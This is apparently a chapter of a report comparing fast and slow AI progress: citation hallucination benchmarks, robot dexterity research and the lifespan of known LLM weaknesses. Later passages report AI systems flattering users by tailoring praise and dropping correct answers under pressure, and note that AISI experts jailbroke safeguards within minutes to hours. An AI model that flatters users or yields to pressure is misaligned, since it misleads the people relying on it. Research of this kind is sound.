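People often ask for more than a date or a name, so HalluHard tests longer answers. It has 950 opening questions: 250 each on law, published research and medical guidelines, and 200 on programming. A second model plays the user and asks two follow-up questions, making each conversation three turns long. The tested model must cite a source for its factual claims, except in programming.

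An automated judge then picks out individual claims, looks up the sources and reads them in full where it can. A claim can fail in two ways:

- In a reference failure, the source does not exist or the model has cited it incorrectly, as with the court decisions that ChatGPT invented in the Avianca case.
- In a content failure, the source does not support the claim, even though it may be real.

Fan and colleagues describe a content failure in which a model cited the real SimpleQA paper for the claim that the test covers "time-sensitive knowledge". The paper actually requires answers that don't change over time. A reader who only checked that the paper existed would have missed the error.

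HalluHard counts a claim as hallucinated if it fails in either way. Claude Opus 4.5 had an average rate of 60.0% without search and 30.2% with it. For GPT-5.2 with reasoning, the rate fell from 53.8% to 38.2%. On the research questions, Fan and colleagues also report the two kinds of failure separately:

| Research questions | Reference failures | Content failures |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5, no search | 38.6% | 83.9% |
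| Claude Opus 4.5, with search | 7.0% | 29.5% |
| GPT-5.2 with reasoning, no search | 28.1% | 73.8% |
| GPT-5.2 with reasoning and search | 6.4% | 51.6% |

With search, both models nearly always cited a real source. But more than half of GPT-5.2's claims had no support in the source it cited. One reason is that the models could not open PDFs from the links they found, and many research papers are available mainly in that format. A model may therefore find a paper's title and summary and guess the rest.

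Fan and colleagues also think the shortage of data contributes, because websites often repeat a paper's title but rarely its details. Claude's rate may be lower partly because it cited more encyclopedias, while GPT-5.2 more often cited research papers.

Search did not always help. On the programming questions, it cut GPT-5.2's rate from 32.2% to 15.8%, but Claude's rose from 25.7% to 29.0%. On the legal questions, GPT-5.2's rate rose slightly with search, from 33.5% to 35.6%.

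Outside programming, the error rate tended to rise in later turns of a conversation, partly because models repeated their earlier mistakes. Between 3% and 20% of the incorrect references in a first answer appeared again later in the conversation. In programming, the error rate fell, apparently because the questions became narrower.

### How to read the 60% figure

A true claim counts as hallucinated if the cited source doesn't support it, so the 60% doesn't mean that Claude Opus 4.5 is wrong about most things. Without search, a model has to recall both the fact and a suitable source from memory. Few people use a chatbot that way when search is available, so the 30% figure is closer to ordinary use. The programming figures are also for whole answers, so one invented function fails an otherwise correct long program.

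The judge also makes mistakes. Two people checked more than 120 claims by hand, and the judge matched their joint verdict on 97.0% of references but only 87.9% of content decisions. The two people agreed with each other on 92.5% of content decisions. An error of a few points would not change the main result, because the gaps between reference and content failure rates are much larger. The tested models are several releases old, though, and newer ones that can open PDFs may do considerably better.

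### Which part of the gap has closed

Guessing on short questions has fallen fastest. On AA-Omniscience, the leading model by net score gave 41 wrong answers per 100 questions in November 2025, and a year later the leader gave 5 on a harder set. This is strong evidence that developers had been rewarding guesses. Not every leading model gets so few wrong, and Claude Fable 5.1 still answers about 22 questions in 100 incorrectly. Users who choose a model by its accuracy will therefore pick one that invents far more answers than the alternatives.

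Recall has improved more slowly. The best accuracy on AA-Omniscience rose from 39% at launch to 68% a year later, which would be a half-life of about 13 months if the questions had stayed the same. The new questions are harder, so the real half-life is probably shorter, which is reasonably consistent with the 11 months on SimpleQA Verified. That pace puts recall between the fast and slow cases, and the most accurate model still can't answer about a third of the questions.

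When a question has a short, published answer, search lets a model answer most of what it can't answer from memory. Search helps much less with detailed answers that depend on what a document says. On HalluHard, even the best set-up failed on about three claims in ten, usually while citing a real source. These failures are harder to notice than an invented court case because the reader has to read the source to find them.

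## What holds back robot hands?

Companies that build robot software say robots have become much better at handling objects since late 2025. Several report success rates above 90% on jobs such as folding shirts and assembling boxes. In the best-documented of these tests, the robots gripped objects with two flat jaws instead of fingers. Some researchers think more data will extend this progress to everything people do with their hands, while others think the robots lack a sense of touch that video can't replace.

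### OpenAI's hand and Google's arms

OpenAI made one of the best-known early attempts at robot dexterity. In 2018 its robot hand, Dactyl, learned to turn a block in its fingers until a chosen side faced the right way. *Solving Rubik's Cube with a Robot Hand* (Akkaya, Andrychowicz and colleagues, 2019) reported that a five-fingered hand could solve the puzzle after practising only in simulation.

To make up for the simulator's inaccuracies, OpenAI's training program kept changing the simulated conditions and made them harder as the policy improved. The policy also had a memory, so it could adjust to the conditions during an attempt, and this ability carried over to the real hand.

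OpenAI said at the time that the hand solved the hardest scrambles in about 20% of attempts, and scrambles that needed 15 turns in about 60%. A conventional program worked out which faces to turn, so the network only had to learn how to handle the cube.

OpenAI closed the robotics team in October 2020. Wojciech Zaremba, who led the team, explained why in *What could make AI conscious?*, a 2021 interview on the podcast Gradient Dissent. He still believed in the approach and thought a robotics company would have carried on. But the team had expected to get far with data its robots generated themselves, and he had since concluded that pretraining improved a model about 100 times more cheaply. Robotics had no comparable data to pretrain on. Zaremba thought the field could move forward with either a natural way to collect a lot of robot data or video models as powerful as the text models of the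 day.

By his account, OpenAI stopped working on robot hands because other domains had more data, which makes it hard to separate the effects of missing data from those of missing effort.

In 2018, Google researchers reported that they had trained a policy on about 580,000 attempts by seven real robot arms to pick objects out of bins. The policy could pick up unfamiliar objects 96% of the time, but that was the only skill it learned.

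In July 2023, Google announced RT-2, a model pretrained on images and text and then trained to produce robot movements directly. The pretraining gave it knowledge that no robot had to collect. Understanding AI's *How Google taught LLMs to control robots and started a robotics boom* describes a test in which researchers put a can of Coca-Cola near framed photos of celebrities and told the robot to move the can to Taylor Swift. The robot did so, although Swift had never appeared in the robot data. Google called RT-2 a vision-language-action model, and most robotics companies have since adopted the design.

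### How a vision-language-action model moves a robot

The company Physical Intelligence has published unusually detailed accounts of its models. Amin, Aniceto and colleagues (2025), in *π*0.6*, describe a robot with two arms that works in a repeating cycle:

1. A network with about 4 billion weights, already pretrained on images and text, reads the instruction, the positions of the joints and the pictures from three cameras. One camera sits between the arms and the others are on the wrists.
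2. The network writes the next small step in words, such as "pick up the coffee cup".
3. A smaller network with 860 million weights, called the action expert, produces joint angles and gripper positions for a short stretch of movement, at 50 settings per second.
4. The robot carries out some of that movement, takes new pictures and starts again.

The action expert can't simply predict the average of the movements in its training data. If half the demonstrators picked up a mug from the left and half from the right, the average movement would run straight into the mug. Physical Intelligence uses a method called flow matching to avoid this. During training, a program blends each recorded movement with random noise:

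blend = η × a + (1 − η) × ω

Here a is the recorded movement, ω is the noise, and η is a number between 0 and 1. The network takes the blend as input and learns to predict ω − a. Suppose the recorded angle of one joint is 30°, the noise is 10° and η is 0.5. The blend is 20° and the correct prediction is −20°. Subtracting half of that from the blend gives 30°, the recorded angle.

When the robot is in use, there is no recorded movement, so the action expert starts with pure noise and removes the predicted difference in small steps until a smooth movement remains. Depending on the starting noise, the result may be a grasp from the left or from the right, but it is rarely the average of the two.

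### Practice on real robots

A policy that only imitates people can't do better than its demonstrations. Its small errors also add up, because they take the robot into positions that the demonstrators never reached. Amin and colleagues therefore had their robots practise each task and improved the policy with reinforcement learning.

People labelled each attempt a success or a failure, and sometimes an operator took over to correct a mistake. A separate network then learned to estimate how many more steps the robot would need from any point in the task. Comparing two of its estimates shows whether the movement in between helped:

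advantage = steps expected before − steps expected after − steps taken

Suppose the network predicts 1,000 more steps, and one second later, after 50 steps, it predicts 900. The advantage is +50, because the estimate fell by 100 steps while only 50 passed. If the robot instead drops the coffee filter during that second and the estimate rises to 1,200, the advantage is −250.

For most tasks, the training program labeled about 40% of the robot's own actions "positive" and the rest "negative". Operators' corrections always counted as positive. The policy trained on all of these labeled actions and, in use, was instructed to produce positive ones, so failed attempts served as examples of what to avoid.

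The company reports these results:

| Task | Time limit | Success rate | Successes per hour after practice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Folding a T-shirt or shorts | 200 seconds | Over 90% | Up 50% |
| Folding a button-up shirt | 500 seconds | Under 90% | More than doubled |
| Making a double espresso | 200 seconds | Over 90% | More than doubled |
| Assembling, labelling and stacking a box | 600 seconds | About 90% for folding and labelling | Doubled |

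Practice also cut the failure rate by about half on the button-up shirt and espresso tasks. In a separate test, the robot had to fold a T-shirt with the collar facing up, starting from a position that usually led to a mistake. After two rounds of 600 attempts, it succeeded 97% of the time. The company also ran the espresso policy for 13 hours straight.

The robot policies trained on far fewer attempts than the 5.3 million answers used in DeepSeek's mathematics training. The T-shirt policy improved over two rounds of 300 attempts each, and box assembly took two rounds of 960. One robot could have made all 1,920 box attempts in about two weeks, even if each had taken the full ten minutes. Slow trials are therefore less of an obstacle than DeepSeek's total suggests, as long as developers start with a good policy. Physical Intelligence had already trained its policy on tens of thousands of hours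 of demonstrations.

But the robots did this practice separately for each task, and people had to label the results, correct mistakes and reset the scene. A company can do that for making espresso but not for every household chore.

### One model for many tasks

The next version reduced the need for separate practice. *π0.7* (Ai, Amin and colleagues, 2026) reports that a single model with about 5 billion weights matched the earlier specialists without extra training on their tasks.

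The improvement came largely from how the company labelled its data. A policy trained on a mixture of skilled, clumsy and failed attempts would normally learn a mediocre blend. Ai and colleagues attached notes to each recording giving its speed, a quality score from 1 to 5, and any mistakes. In use, the robot is asked for a fast, high-quality attempt without mistakes. An image-generating model also draws what the scene should look like a moment later, which can specify a grasp more exactly than words. That model learned partly from ordinary video, so it is a modest version of the second route Zaremba described.

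The same policy can also control unfamiliar robots. According to The Decoder, the company says the policy folded T-shirts with 80% success on a pair of industrial arms for which nobody had collected folding data. Experienced human operators did about as well on their first attempts with those arms.

Success on new tasks can still depend heavily on how the instructions are worded. According to BusinessGhana, a member of the research team said that an early air-fryer test succeeded only 5% of the time, but that this rose to 95% after half an hour of rewording the instructions. The policy could evidently already make the necessary movements, much as some language models store facts that they fail to recall.

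### Brooks's argument about touch

In *Why Today's Humanoids Won't Learn Dexterity*, Rodney Brooks predicts that training on video and demonstrations will not give robots humanlike dexterity. Brooks has built robots for decades, including the Roomba vacuum cleaner. His current company makes wheeled warehouse robots, so he competes with humanoid makers for investors.

Supporters of large-scale training point out that speech recognition, image labelling and language models all improved greatly once developers replaced hand-written rules with learning from data. Brooks replies that engineers had prepared the data in all three cases. Before a speech system learns from a microphone's signal, for example, engineers usually split the signal into frequency bands, using methods developed for telephone networks to preserve what a listener needs. Nobody has an equivalent technology for recording touch,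 storing it and playing it back.

People rely heavily on touch. Brooks cites research that found about 17,000 pressure receptors in the hairless skin of a hand, with around 1,000 at each fingertip. Some detect the tiny vibrations of an object starting to slip. In a video from Roland Johansson's laboratory in Sweden, a woman takes a match from a box and lights it in seven seconds. When her fingertips are numb, she fumbles and drops matches and takes about four times as long.

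In 2025 Figure and Tesla, two leading humanoid companies, both planned to train their robots mainly on video. Tesla had workers wear helmets and backpacks with five cameras while they folded shirts and picked things up. If Brooks is right, such video leaves out the forces a robot needs to learn, no matter how many hours are recorded.

Teleoperation leaves out much of the same information. Brooks quotes his colleague Benjie Holson, who estimates that operators are precise to within 1 to 3 centimetres, feel almost nothing through the robot and can do little with its fingers except open and close them. These limits matter little for towels and T-shirts, since a camera can show whether the gripper is holding the cloth, which may be why so many robot demonstrations involve laundry.

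The match experiment is weaker evidence than it looks. Losing touch made the woman slow and clumsy, but she still lit the match. However, she had a lifetime of practice with working fingertips and could still feel the forces in her muscles, which may have helped her.

Physical Intelligence's espresso robot is better evidence against the strong version of the argument. It presses ground coffee into a filter and locks the filter into the machine, which takes force as well as accuracy. It has no touch sensors and relies on cameras and the positions of its joints and grippers. Those positions may be a crude substitute for touch, since an arm that stops short of its target has probably met resistance, but they would not help a robot feel a glass begin to slip.

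Brooks leaves open the possibility that engineers can give robots a sense of touch. He describes an MIT device that holds a robot hand about 10 centimetres from the wearer's own. The robot hand copies the wearer's finger movements and records what its touch sensors detect, while the wearer feels some of the force on the robot's joints. Brooks thinks university projects like this should get some of the money now going to humanoid companies.

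### Why most robots still use two jaws

Robots would also need hands that can make use of better data. The parallel-jaw gripper, which has two flat fingers that move together and apart, dates from the mid-1960s. It is still the most common robot hand, according to Brooks, and one German supplier sells more than 1,000 varieties. Researchers have built many hands with jointed fingers, but he says none has been strong, tough and long-lasting enough for factories.

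The design requirements for a robot hand conflict. A jointed finger needs motors or cables for every joint, and anything small enough to fit inside the finger tends to be weak. Touch sensors have to sit on the surface, where they take the most wear. Companies that want a reliable product can often avoid these problems by changing the task. Brooks notes that online retailers' packaging and the suction cups that lift it have developed together, so soft packages are now easier to pick up by suction than any other way.

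A robot may not need a humanlike hand for most paid work. Ryu, Ahn and Cho argue in *Hand dexterity remains a barrier to automation* that the number of fingers matters less than which failures a hand can cope with, such as an object that slips or a part the camera can't see. They work for RLWRLD, which builds robots with dexterous hands, so they are not simply defending the use of grippers.

Better software can make a two-jawed gripper much more capable, but the gripper still can't roll a pen between its fingers. This helps explain why robots can be useful for packing and folding while remaining far from general dexterity.

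### Generalist's half a million hours

The company Generalist has made the most ambitious claims for training on large amounts of data. It gives people wearable devices that record their hands at work in homes, warehouses and factories, and by April 2026 it had more than half a million hours of recordings. That is about 57 years, compared with one year in the largest robot dataset that Goldberg used in his calculation. Generalist pretrains its models on this human data, then adds about an hour of robot recordings for each task.

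The company published these success rates:

| Task | No pretraining | GEN-0 (November 2025) | GEN-1 (April 2026) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Servicing robot vacuums | 2% | 50% | 99% |
| Folding boxes | 13% | 81% | 99% |
| Packing phones | 42% | 62% | 99% |
| Average | 19% | 64% | 99% |

If these figures are right, the average error fell from 36% to 1% in five months, a half-life of about one month, which is shorter than on ARC-AGI-2. But the company chose these three tasks and says that others it tried did not reach 99%, so the result doesn't show that robot dexterity in general is improving this fast.

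Generalist also shows long runs without human help, including folding 86 T-shirts in a row and packing more than 1,800 blocks in a row. A robot with a 99% success rate would have a 42% chance of folding 86 shirts without a failure, so that rate could explain the shirt run. It would have almost no chance of packing 1,800 blocks without a failure, so Generalist's success rate on blocks must be well above 99%. But packing identical blocks is one of the simplest handling tasks.

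The next model needed less data for each task. According to Generalist's *GEN-1.5 Embodied Foundation Models are One-Shot Learners*, from August 2026, the robot can watch a single demonstration of 3 to 12 seconds, then attempt the task without further training. It succeeded 59% of the time on average across ten short tasks. With five minutes of demonstrations and very little training, that rose to 83%. The company's examples include opening jars, undoing zips and taking money out of a wallet.

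These results matter for the missing-data explanation because, if pretraining reduces the data needed for a new task from hours to minutes, robots may need fewer total hours of data than language models do. But an 83% success rate is poor for a job that a person would otherwise do, and the tasks last only seconds.

They don't settle the argument with Brooks either. Unlike a camera on a helmet, Generalist's devices record the movements of handheld grippers as well as video. The wearer can also feel the objects directly, which the company says makes the recordings faster and more fluent than teleoperation. So even if the model receives no touch data, it learns from people who could feel what they were handling.

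### Several claims to the first scaling law

Sartor and Thompson found scaling trends in robotics in 2024. In November 2025, Generalist's *GEN-0 / Embodied Foundation Models That Scale with Physical Interaction* presented scaling laws that the company later described as the first in robotics. Nine months after GEN-0, Dyna Robotics (2026) announced the "first true scaling law in robotics powered entirely by human data", for a model pretrained on more than a million hours of first-person video.

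Some of this evidence is about how well a model predicts actions rather than how well a robot handles objects. Generalist shows that GEN-1.5's error in predicting the next action kept falling over eight months of training. Lower error generally helps, but a robot can predict thousands of movements well and still drop a cup because of a single bad prediction. Developers also need to know how quickly success rates rise on tasks they did not choose in advance.

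Developers have begun to use this approach for robots with fingers. Nature Will (2026) says it pretrained Natura-1, a 50-billion-weight model for controlling dexterous hands, on more than a million hours of human data. Its October announcement gives no success rates.

### Tests with less room for selection

The Toyota Research Institute tested its own policies in 2025, but it took more care than most companies to avoid bias. Its staff ran the policies in random order without knowing which was which, over about 1,800 real attempts and 47,000 simulated ones. Policies pretrained on about 1,700 hours of varied data needed only a fifth to a third as much data to learn new tasks as policies trained from scratch. This supports the case for scaling, though the gains are smaller than those Generalist advertises.

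Household chores were much harder. The 2025 BEHAVIOR challenge set 50 chores in a simulated home, and many involved moving between rooms and handling several objects. The winning team built on a model released by Physical Intelligence and earned about 26% of the available credit, counting partly finished chores. That result predates π0.7 and GEN-1, and newer models might do considerably better. Still, the winning policy was far from capable of general housework, even though its successors fold shirts with over 90% success.

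Ryu and colleagues say the field has no shared way to measure dexterity. They propose a benchmark called DexBench, based on 18 basic actions that recur across factories, warehouses and service work. Their claim is somewhat too strong, because academic researchers had already set up RoboArena, where evaluators at several universities compare pairs of policies on real robot arms without knowing which is which. But buyers still can't look up how two commercial robots compare on the same job.

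### Robots at work and the people who help them

In February 2026 Physical Intelligence described a laundry robot that Weave Robotics ran at Sea Breeze Cleaners. RoboHorizon's *Physical Intelligence AI Hits 92% Autonomy in Real-World Robot Trials* (2026) reports that the robot worked without help 92% of the time, so a person had to help for about five minutes of every hour. If the interruptions never overlapped, one operator could look after 12 such robots, which would already save a lot of labour.

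Another customer told Physical Intelligence that newer models had raised success rates and reduced fatigue in its "remote intervention team". A video of a robot at work may therefore leave out the remote staff who step in, an important part of the system. Construction Physics' *Understanding the AI That Drives Robots* lists impressive demonstrations from 2026, including Figure's robots sorting packages for hours and unloading a dishwasher, but advises readers to treat them with great caution. An hour of successful sorting is weak evidence of reliability unless the company also reports how many hours it filmed and how often people intervened.

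More outside companies are now testing robot models on their own tasks. Physical Intelligence's *Frontier Models for Every Robot* (2026) announced in October that customers could train the company's latest models on their own recordings. One customer, Almond, had a robot smoothing the edges of metal parts after four days of work on the policy. The announcement gives no success rates, and some customers had trouble with the network connection to the model.

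Each customer had different problems. One robot was given a garment that was inside out, and another couldn't keep an ingredient in its scoop. Each time, the fix was to record more demonstrations, retrain the model and test it again. Every new job brings its own rare problems, even though this process looks like ordinary engineering progress.

### Why walking improved first

Robot walking also improved slowly for a time. Zaremba said that people could make humanoids walk in simulation but that "none of it works in reality". Five years later, Ryu and colleagues described walking as "largely solved". It improved quickly once policies trained in simulation worked on real robots, and cheaper hardware helped. Understanding Robots' *Why the emergence of robotics APIs is a big deal* credits Unitree's G1, a low-cost humanoid released in 2024, with a boom in new methods.

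A walking simulator mostly has to model the robot's own body, which its maker can measure exactly, and a few contacts between hard feet and the ground. Developers can vary the friction and weight during training until the policy learns to walk under all of those conditions. Bent knees and short steps work on most floors, and a robot that stumbles can often recover by taking another step.

Handling objects has no equally safe style. To hold an object of mass m between two fingers, each finger must press with a force of at least

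N = m × g / (2 × μ)

where g is the strength of gravity, 9.8 in metric units, and μ measures the friction between finger and object. For a half-kilogram bottle with μ = 0.5, each finger has to press with about 5 newtons. If the bottle is wet and μ drops to 0.2, it takes about 12. A robot could always use the stronger grip on bottles, but the same habit would crush a ripe strawberry.

Small simulator errors can also change the outcome completely. An object held with just enough force slides if the grip weakens slightly, so a policy that relies on the wrong friction value may fail every time. When several fingers touch an object, each contact can hold or slip separately.

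Soft objects are also hard to simulate because their shape takes so many numbers to describe. The pose of a humanoid with 29 joints takes 29 angles. A shirt has no joints, so a simulator might represent it as a grid of 50 by 50 points, each with three coordinates, for a total of 7,500 numbers. Any part of the cloth can touch any other part, so there are about 3 million pairs of points that could come into contact. The developer also has to know how stiff and slippery the real fabric is. A Rubik's cube has hard parts of known shape, which helps explain why OpenAI could train its robot hand entirely in simulation in 2019, while laundry robots still learn mainly from real cloth.

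Simulation may be more useful for showing a robot what to do than for teaching it how objects behave. Generalist recorded demonstrations in a simulator and gave them to GEN-1.5, which had never trained on simulated data. For some tasks, the real robot then repeated the task with real objects, including ones of a different size. The simulated friction did not need to be accurate because the model had learned about real friction from people's hands.

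## Which explanation separates slow domains from fast ones?

Each of the five explanations fits at least one slow domain, but researchers proposed them with those domains in mind. A fair test also requires checking whether the same obstacles were absent where progress was fast, and finding out what share of language models' weaknesses last for years. If most do, jailbreaks and false answers about obscure facts need no special explanation.

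### How long a weakness usually lasts

Queen and Zou (2026), in *The shelf life of LLM findings*, re-tested 50 widely cited findings about language models, on subjects from arithmetic to cultural bias. Researchers had published the findings between late 2022 and late 2025. Queen and Zou repeated each test on 20 models that eight developers released between July 2024 and September 2026. They then fitted a trend line across the release dates and calculated how much of the original effect was left:

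e = fitted effect in September 2026 / effect in the original paper

A finding has expired if e is 0.2 or less. In a 2023 test, for example, 55% of the works ChatGPT cited in short literature reviews did not exist, so this finding would expire once the trend line fell to a fifth of that, or 11%. Recent models such as GPT-6.1 Sol and Claude Sonnet 5.5 rarely invent citations.

| Verdict | Findings | Examples |
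|---|---|---|
| Expired | 22 | Miscounting letters, inventing citations, dropping a correct answer when the user objects |
| Weakened | 17 | Jailbreaks, prompt injection, false answers in niche subjects, trouble reversing a learned fact |
| Persists | 8 | Mostly preferences and judgments |
| Strengthened | 3 | Praising what the user likes, favouring their own writing when acting as judges, choosing uneven "random" numbers |

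The expired findings lasted about 16 months after publication on average, according to UA.News' *New AI models almost stop inventing academic references*, which summarises a report in Nature. Falling to a fifth takes about 2.3 halvings, so 16 months implies a half-life of roughly seven months if the effect shrank at a steady rate, close to the six months for short computer chores. Individual findings varied widely, from about six weeks for models overcomplicating simple arithmetic to more than three years for their describing Black women as "resilient" unusually often.

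The 16-month average understates how long weaknesses last. It covers only the 22 findings that expired. The other 28 still hold, so the typical lifetime of all 50 must be longer. Lifetimes are also counted from publication, which can come long after the test. *The Half-Lives of Generative-AI Evidence* (2026) estimated that the newest model in one study was about 21 days old at publication, while GPT-5 was about 274 days old when another study that included it came out. Turner (2026), in *The Shelf Life of LLM findings*, points to an April 2026 paper that drew conclusions about generative AI from GPT-4o, a model released in 2024.

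Some of these lifetimes may be shorter because the flaws became famous. Once a flaw such as miscounting the letters in "strawberry" becomes a running joke, developers can train on that exact question without fixing the broader weakness. The analysis also hasn't been peer-reviewed and doesn't cover robots.

Still, it makes two of the slow domains look less exceptional. Niche hallucinations and jailbreaks are both among the 17 findings that weakened, while 11 others held up better or grew. The jailbreak result is limited because Queen and Zou repeated the original set-ups, which tested newer models against old attacks rather than the new ones an adaptive attacker would use.

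### What the lasting weaknesses have in common

Most of the findings that no longer hold were failures of ability, whereas Queen and Zou describe the lasting ones as mostly matters of preference and judgment. This fits the view that progress is faster where results are easy to check. A program can check how many letters are in a word, but not how much praise an essay deserves.

Flattery allows a closer comparison, because one form of it faded while another grew. Models used to abandon correct answers when a user objected, but that finding no longer holds. *Low-Cost Assays for Measuring Model Behavior Across Vendors and Releases* (2026) likewise found that whether a model holds its position under pressure depends on its generation, while how it does so depends on the company that built it. But models now adjust their praise to the user's tastes more than they did in the original study. Developers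 have a correct answer to check against only in the first case.

Small models still abandon correct answers under other kinds of pressure. Search Engine Journal's *It Was There A Minute Ago* describes MemToC, a test in which a model answers a question correctly and a software tool then returns a false answer. Four open models kept their correct answers only 6.5% to 17.1% of the time.

The two forms of flattery differ in developers' incentives as well as in how easily they can be checked, because users like praise. WTOP News' *AI is giving bad advice to flatter its users* (2026) reports on a study in the journal Science, in which 11 AI systems endorsed users' actions 49% more often than other people did. Participants preferred and trusted the flattering chatbots, which the researchers said creates "perverse incentives for sycophancy to persist". The Decoder's *AI sycophancy makes people less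 likely to apologize* adds that nobody can check this kind of approval against an objective truth. This flattery was therefore harder for developers to reduce, and they had less reason to reduce it.

Developers' lack of motive seems to better explain why models still match their praise to the user's taste. A tester can ask a model to assess the same essay twice, saying first that they like it and then that they dislike it. If the two assessments differ, the model is flattering the user. Developers could run this test millions of times because it doesn't require people to agree on how good the essay is.

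Random numbers also fit the effort explanation better. A program can test thousands of choices for evenness in seconds, yet models' choices became less even. *Low-Cost Assays for Measuring Model Behavior Across Vendors and Releases* found a similar lack of variety in words. Of 44 models asked to pick a word, 27 picked "serendipity" at least once in four tries. Few customers would pay to fix this, since a model can run a short program to get a random number. Training may also make the problem worse, because rewarding answers individually makes a model more likely to repeat whatever scored well.

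Findings about preference and judgment don't always last, either. Six of the 11 about flattery and deception expired, and seven of the 10 about models as judges and reviewers expired or weakened.

### Six cases against five explanations

The table below compares the three slow domains with the three fast cases. "Yes" means the obstacle was clearly present once developers started working seriously on the problem.

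| Case | Adapting attacker | Missing data | Costly checking | Judged by rare failures | Effort elsewhere |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Jailbreaks (slow) | Yes | Partly | Partly | Yes | Partly |
| Obscure facts (slow) | No | Partly | No | Partly | Yes |
| Robot hands (slow) | No | Yes | Yes | Partly | Partly |
| ARC-AGI-2 puzzles (fast) | No | No | No | No | No |
| Research mathematics (fast) | No | No | No | No | No |
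| Short computer chores (fast) | No | Yes | No | No | No |

Several of these entries are open to dispute. Data for jailbreaks are partly missing, because developers can generate any number of harmful requests for training but have no examples of attacks that nobody has invented yet. Checking is similar, because a judge can grade one reply in seconds but can't grade the reply to every possible input.

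Missing data only partly explains the slow progress on obscure facts, because the leading models have already stored many of them. Calderon and colleagues found this for facts in Wikipedia. *Understanding Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2026) reports that GPT-5.2, Gemini 3.1 Pro, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and DeepSeek V3.2 all gave some wrong answers even though separate questions showed that they had the relevant knowledge. Gemini helped write some of the questions, so the test is a poor way to rank the models, but all four failed in this way. Missing data still matters because many obscure facts never reach Wikipedia.

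Computer chores get a "yes" because the web has many instructions for using software but few recordings of people's clicks and keystrokes as they use it. Robot developers face much the same shortage, but a company training a model on computer chores can run thousands of virtual desktops at once and let the model produce its own practice data.

Strict standards explain only part of the slow progress on obscure facts and robot dexterity, because AI systems also did poorly under lenient standards. When AA-Omniscience launched, even the model with the best net score gave 31 false answers per 100 questions. The winning policy in the 2025 BEHAVIOR challenge earned about a quarter of the credit for household chores.

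Three of the explanations misclassify at least one case when used alone. The presence of attackers explains slow progress on jailbreaks but not on obscure facts or robot dexterity. Difficulty of checking can't explain slow progress on obscure facts, because a program can mark those answers instantly. The missing-data explanation wrongly classifies computer chores as slow, and if "partly" doesn't count as missing, it also fails to identify two of the slow domains.

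The other two explanations sort all six cases correctly if "partly" counts as "yes", but this is weak evidence for either. Whether people judge a task by its rare failures depends on the people as well as the task. If they demanded 99.9% reliability from computer agents, short chores would count as slow even if the models stayed the same. Difficulty can also reduce effort. OpenAI closed its robot-hand team after concluding that robotics lacked the data for pretraining, so low effort was partly a result of the slow progress it is supposed to explain.

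A two-part rule separates slow domains from fast ones better than any single factor. A domain is slow if attackers adapt, or if the data are missing and developers can't easily produce them through practice. Computer chores are a fast domain because models can easily practice on virtual desktops. Practice can't teach a model a birthday it has never read, and robots take far longer to practice with real objects than chatbots take to practice on a virtual desktop.

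But six cases are too few to confirm a rule designed to fit them. The rule does reasonably well on cases outside the table, correctly classifying image classifiers as slow and invented citations as fast, since published papers appear in many places online. It wrongly predicts fast progress on tailored praise and random numbers, which face no attacker and no shortage of data. If developers never tried hard to fix those two, they are neglected problems rather than slow domains as defined here. If developers did try, the rule is wrong. Outsiders have little way of knowing whether they tried.

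### Comparisons that hold more constant

Jailbreaks and mathematics differ in the task, the training, the test and often the company. Comparing puzzles with facts removes some of these differences, because Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro and Gemini 3 Pro were both tested on each. On ARC-AGI-1, a puzzle test, the score rose from 41% to 75%, according to Morris and colleagues. The error therefore fell from 59% to 25% in about eight months, a half-life of six and a half months. On SimpleQA Verified, which tests factual recall, the error's half-life was about 11 months. Recall therefore improved more slowly even with the developer, the models and the period held constant. Google may still have put more work into puzzles, and the two tests may respond differently to equal gains in ability.

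Comparisons within a domain hold even more constant. When AISI's experts attacked one model, they took about five hours to break its safeguards against biological misuse and about ten minutes to break those against other harms. In both areas attackers could adapt and needed only one success, so this is the best evidence that defensive effort matters even against an adapting attacker. The comparison doesn't fully isolate effort, because strict filters bother fewer honest users in biology than in other areas. The experts may also have known less about biology than about computer security, which would have slowed the biological attack regardless of the safeguards.

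Tests of recall and abstention use the same questions and answer key, so the difficulty of checking answers can't explain why abstention improved faster. Recalling a new fact requires the data and a way to retrieve them, while abstaining requires only an estimate of the model's uncertainty and an incentive to act on it. Gemini 3.1 Pro gave fewer wrong answers than Gemini 3 Pro with almost no change in accuracy, which suggests a change in incentives rather than knowledge, though a separate filter for doubtful answers could have had the same effect.

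Differences between companies also suggest that guessing depends on training choices. *Bigger models are not the way* (2026), a post on the personal blog arrowtsx.dev, lists conditional hallucination rates from AA-Omniscience as of June 2026. They range from 28% for GLM-5.2 to 86% for GPT-5.5 and 94% for DeepSeek V4 Pro, which has about twice as many weights as GLM-5.2. Size didn't prevent guessing, but these models differ in too many other ways to tell from the list what did.

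*HALLMARK* (2026) offers a cleaner test of missing data. Researchers gave language models bibliography entries and had them pick out the fabricated ones. Every model raised far more false alarms on genuine papers from 2024 and 2025 than on genuine papers from 2021 to 2023. The task was identical, and the main difference was how much the models could have read about the papers. Models might also be more likely to flag recent dates in general, which would exaggerate the effect. The models flagged nearly every recent paper as fake, whereas in other settings a lack of data leads them to invent answers. Missing data therefore explains why a model lacks the answer, but not whether it will reject something real or make something up.

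In robotics, walking and handling objects both involve slow trials on real machines, but developers can simulate walking far more accurately. Walking improved earlier, which supports the two-part rule because simulation supplied data that real trials were too slow to provide. Cheaper hardware may also have helped, as may a cautious gait's tolerance for error. Comparing how the same hand learns to handle rigid and soft objects, with the same training budget, would better isolate the effect of simulation accuracy.

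### How the choice of measure changes the verdict

Half-lives allow a rough comparison across all these domains, but two measures of the same domain can give opposite answers:

| Measure | Change | Half-life |
|---|---|---|
| ARC-AGI-2, errors | 97% to 7.5% in 14 months | 3.8 months |
| Short computer chores, errors | 56.1% to 14.0% in a year | 6 months |
| AA-Omniscience, lowest conditional hallucination rate of a notable model | 28% to 4% in a year | About 4 months |
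| AA-Omniscience, questions the most accurate model can't answer correctly | 46% to 32% in a year | About 23 months |
| Biological misuse, chance that one jailbreak attempt works | Down about 40-fold in six months | About 5 weeks |
| Leading systems that AISI's experts could jailbreak | 100% throughout | No decline |
| CIFAR-10 images misclassified under attack | 56.0% to 26.3% in about 6.2 years | 5.7 years |
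| Three robot tasks that Generalist chose | 36% to 1% in five months | About 1 month |

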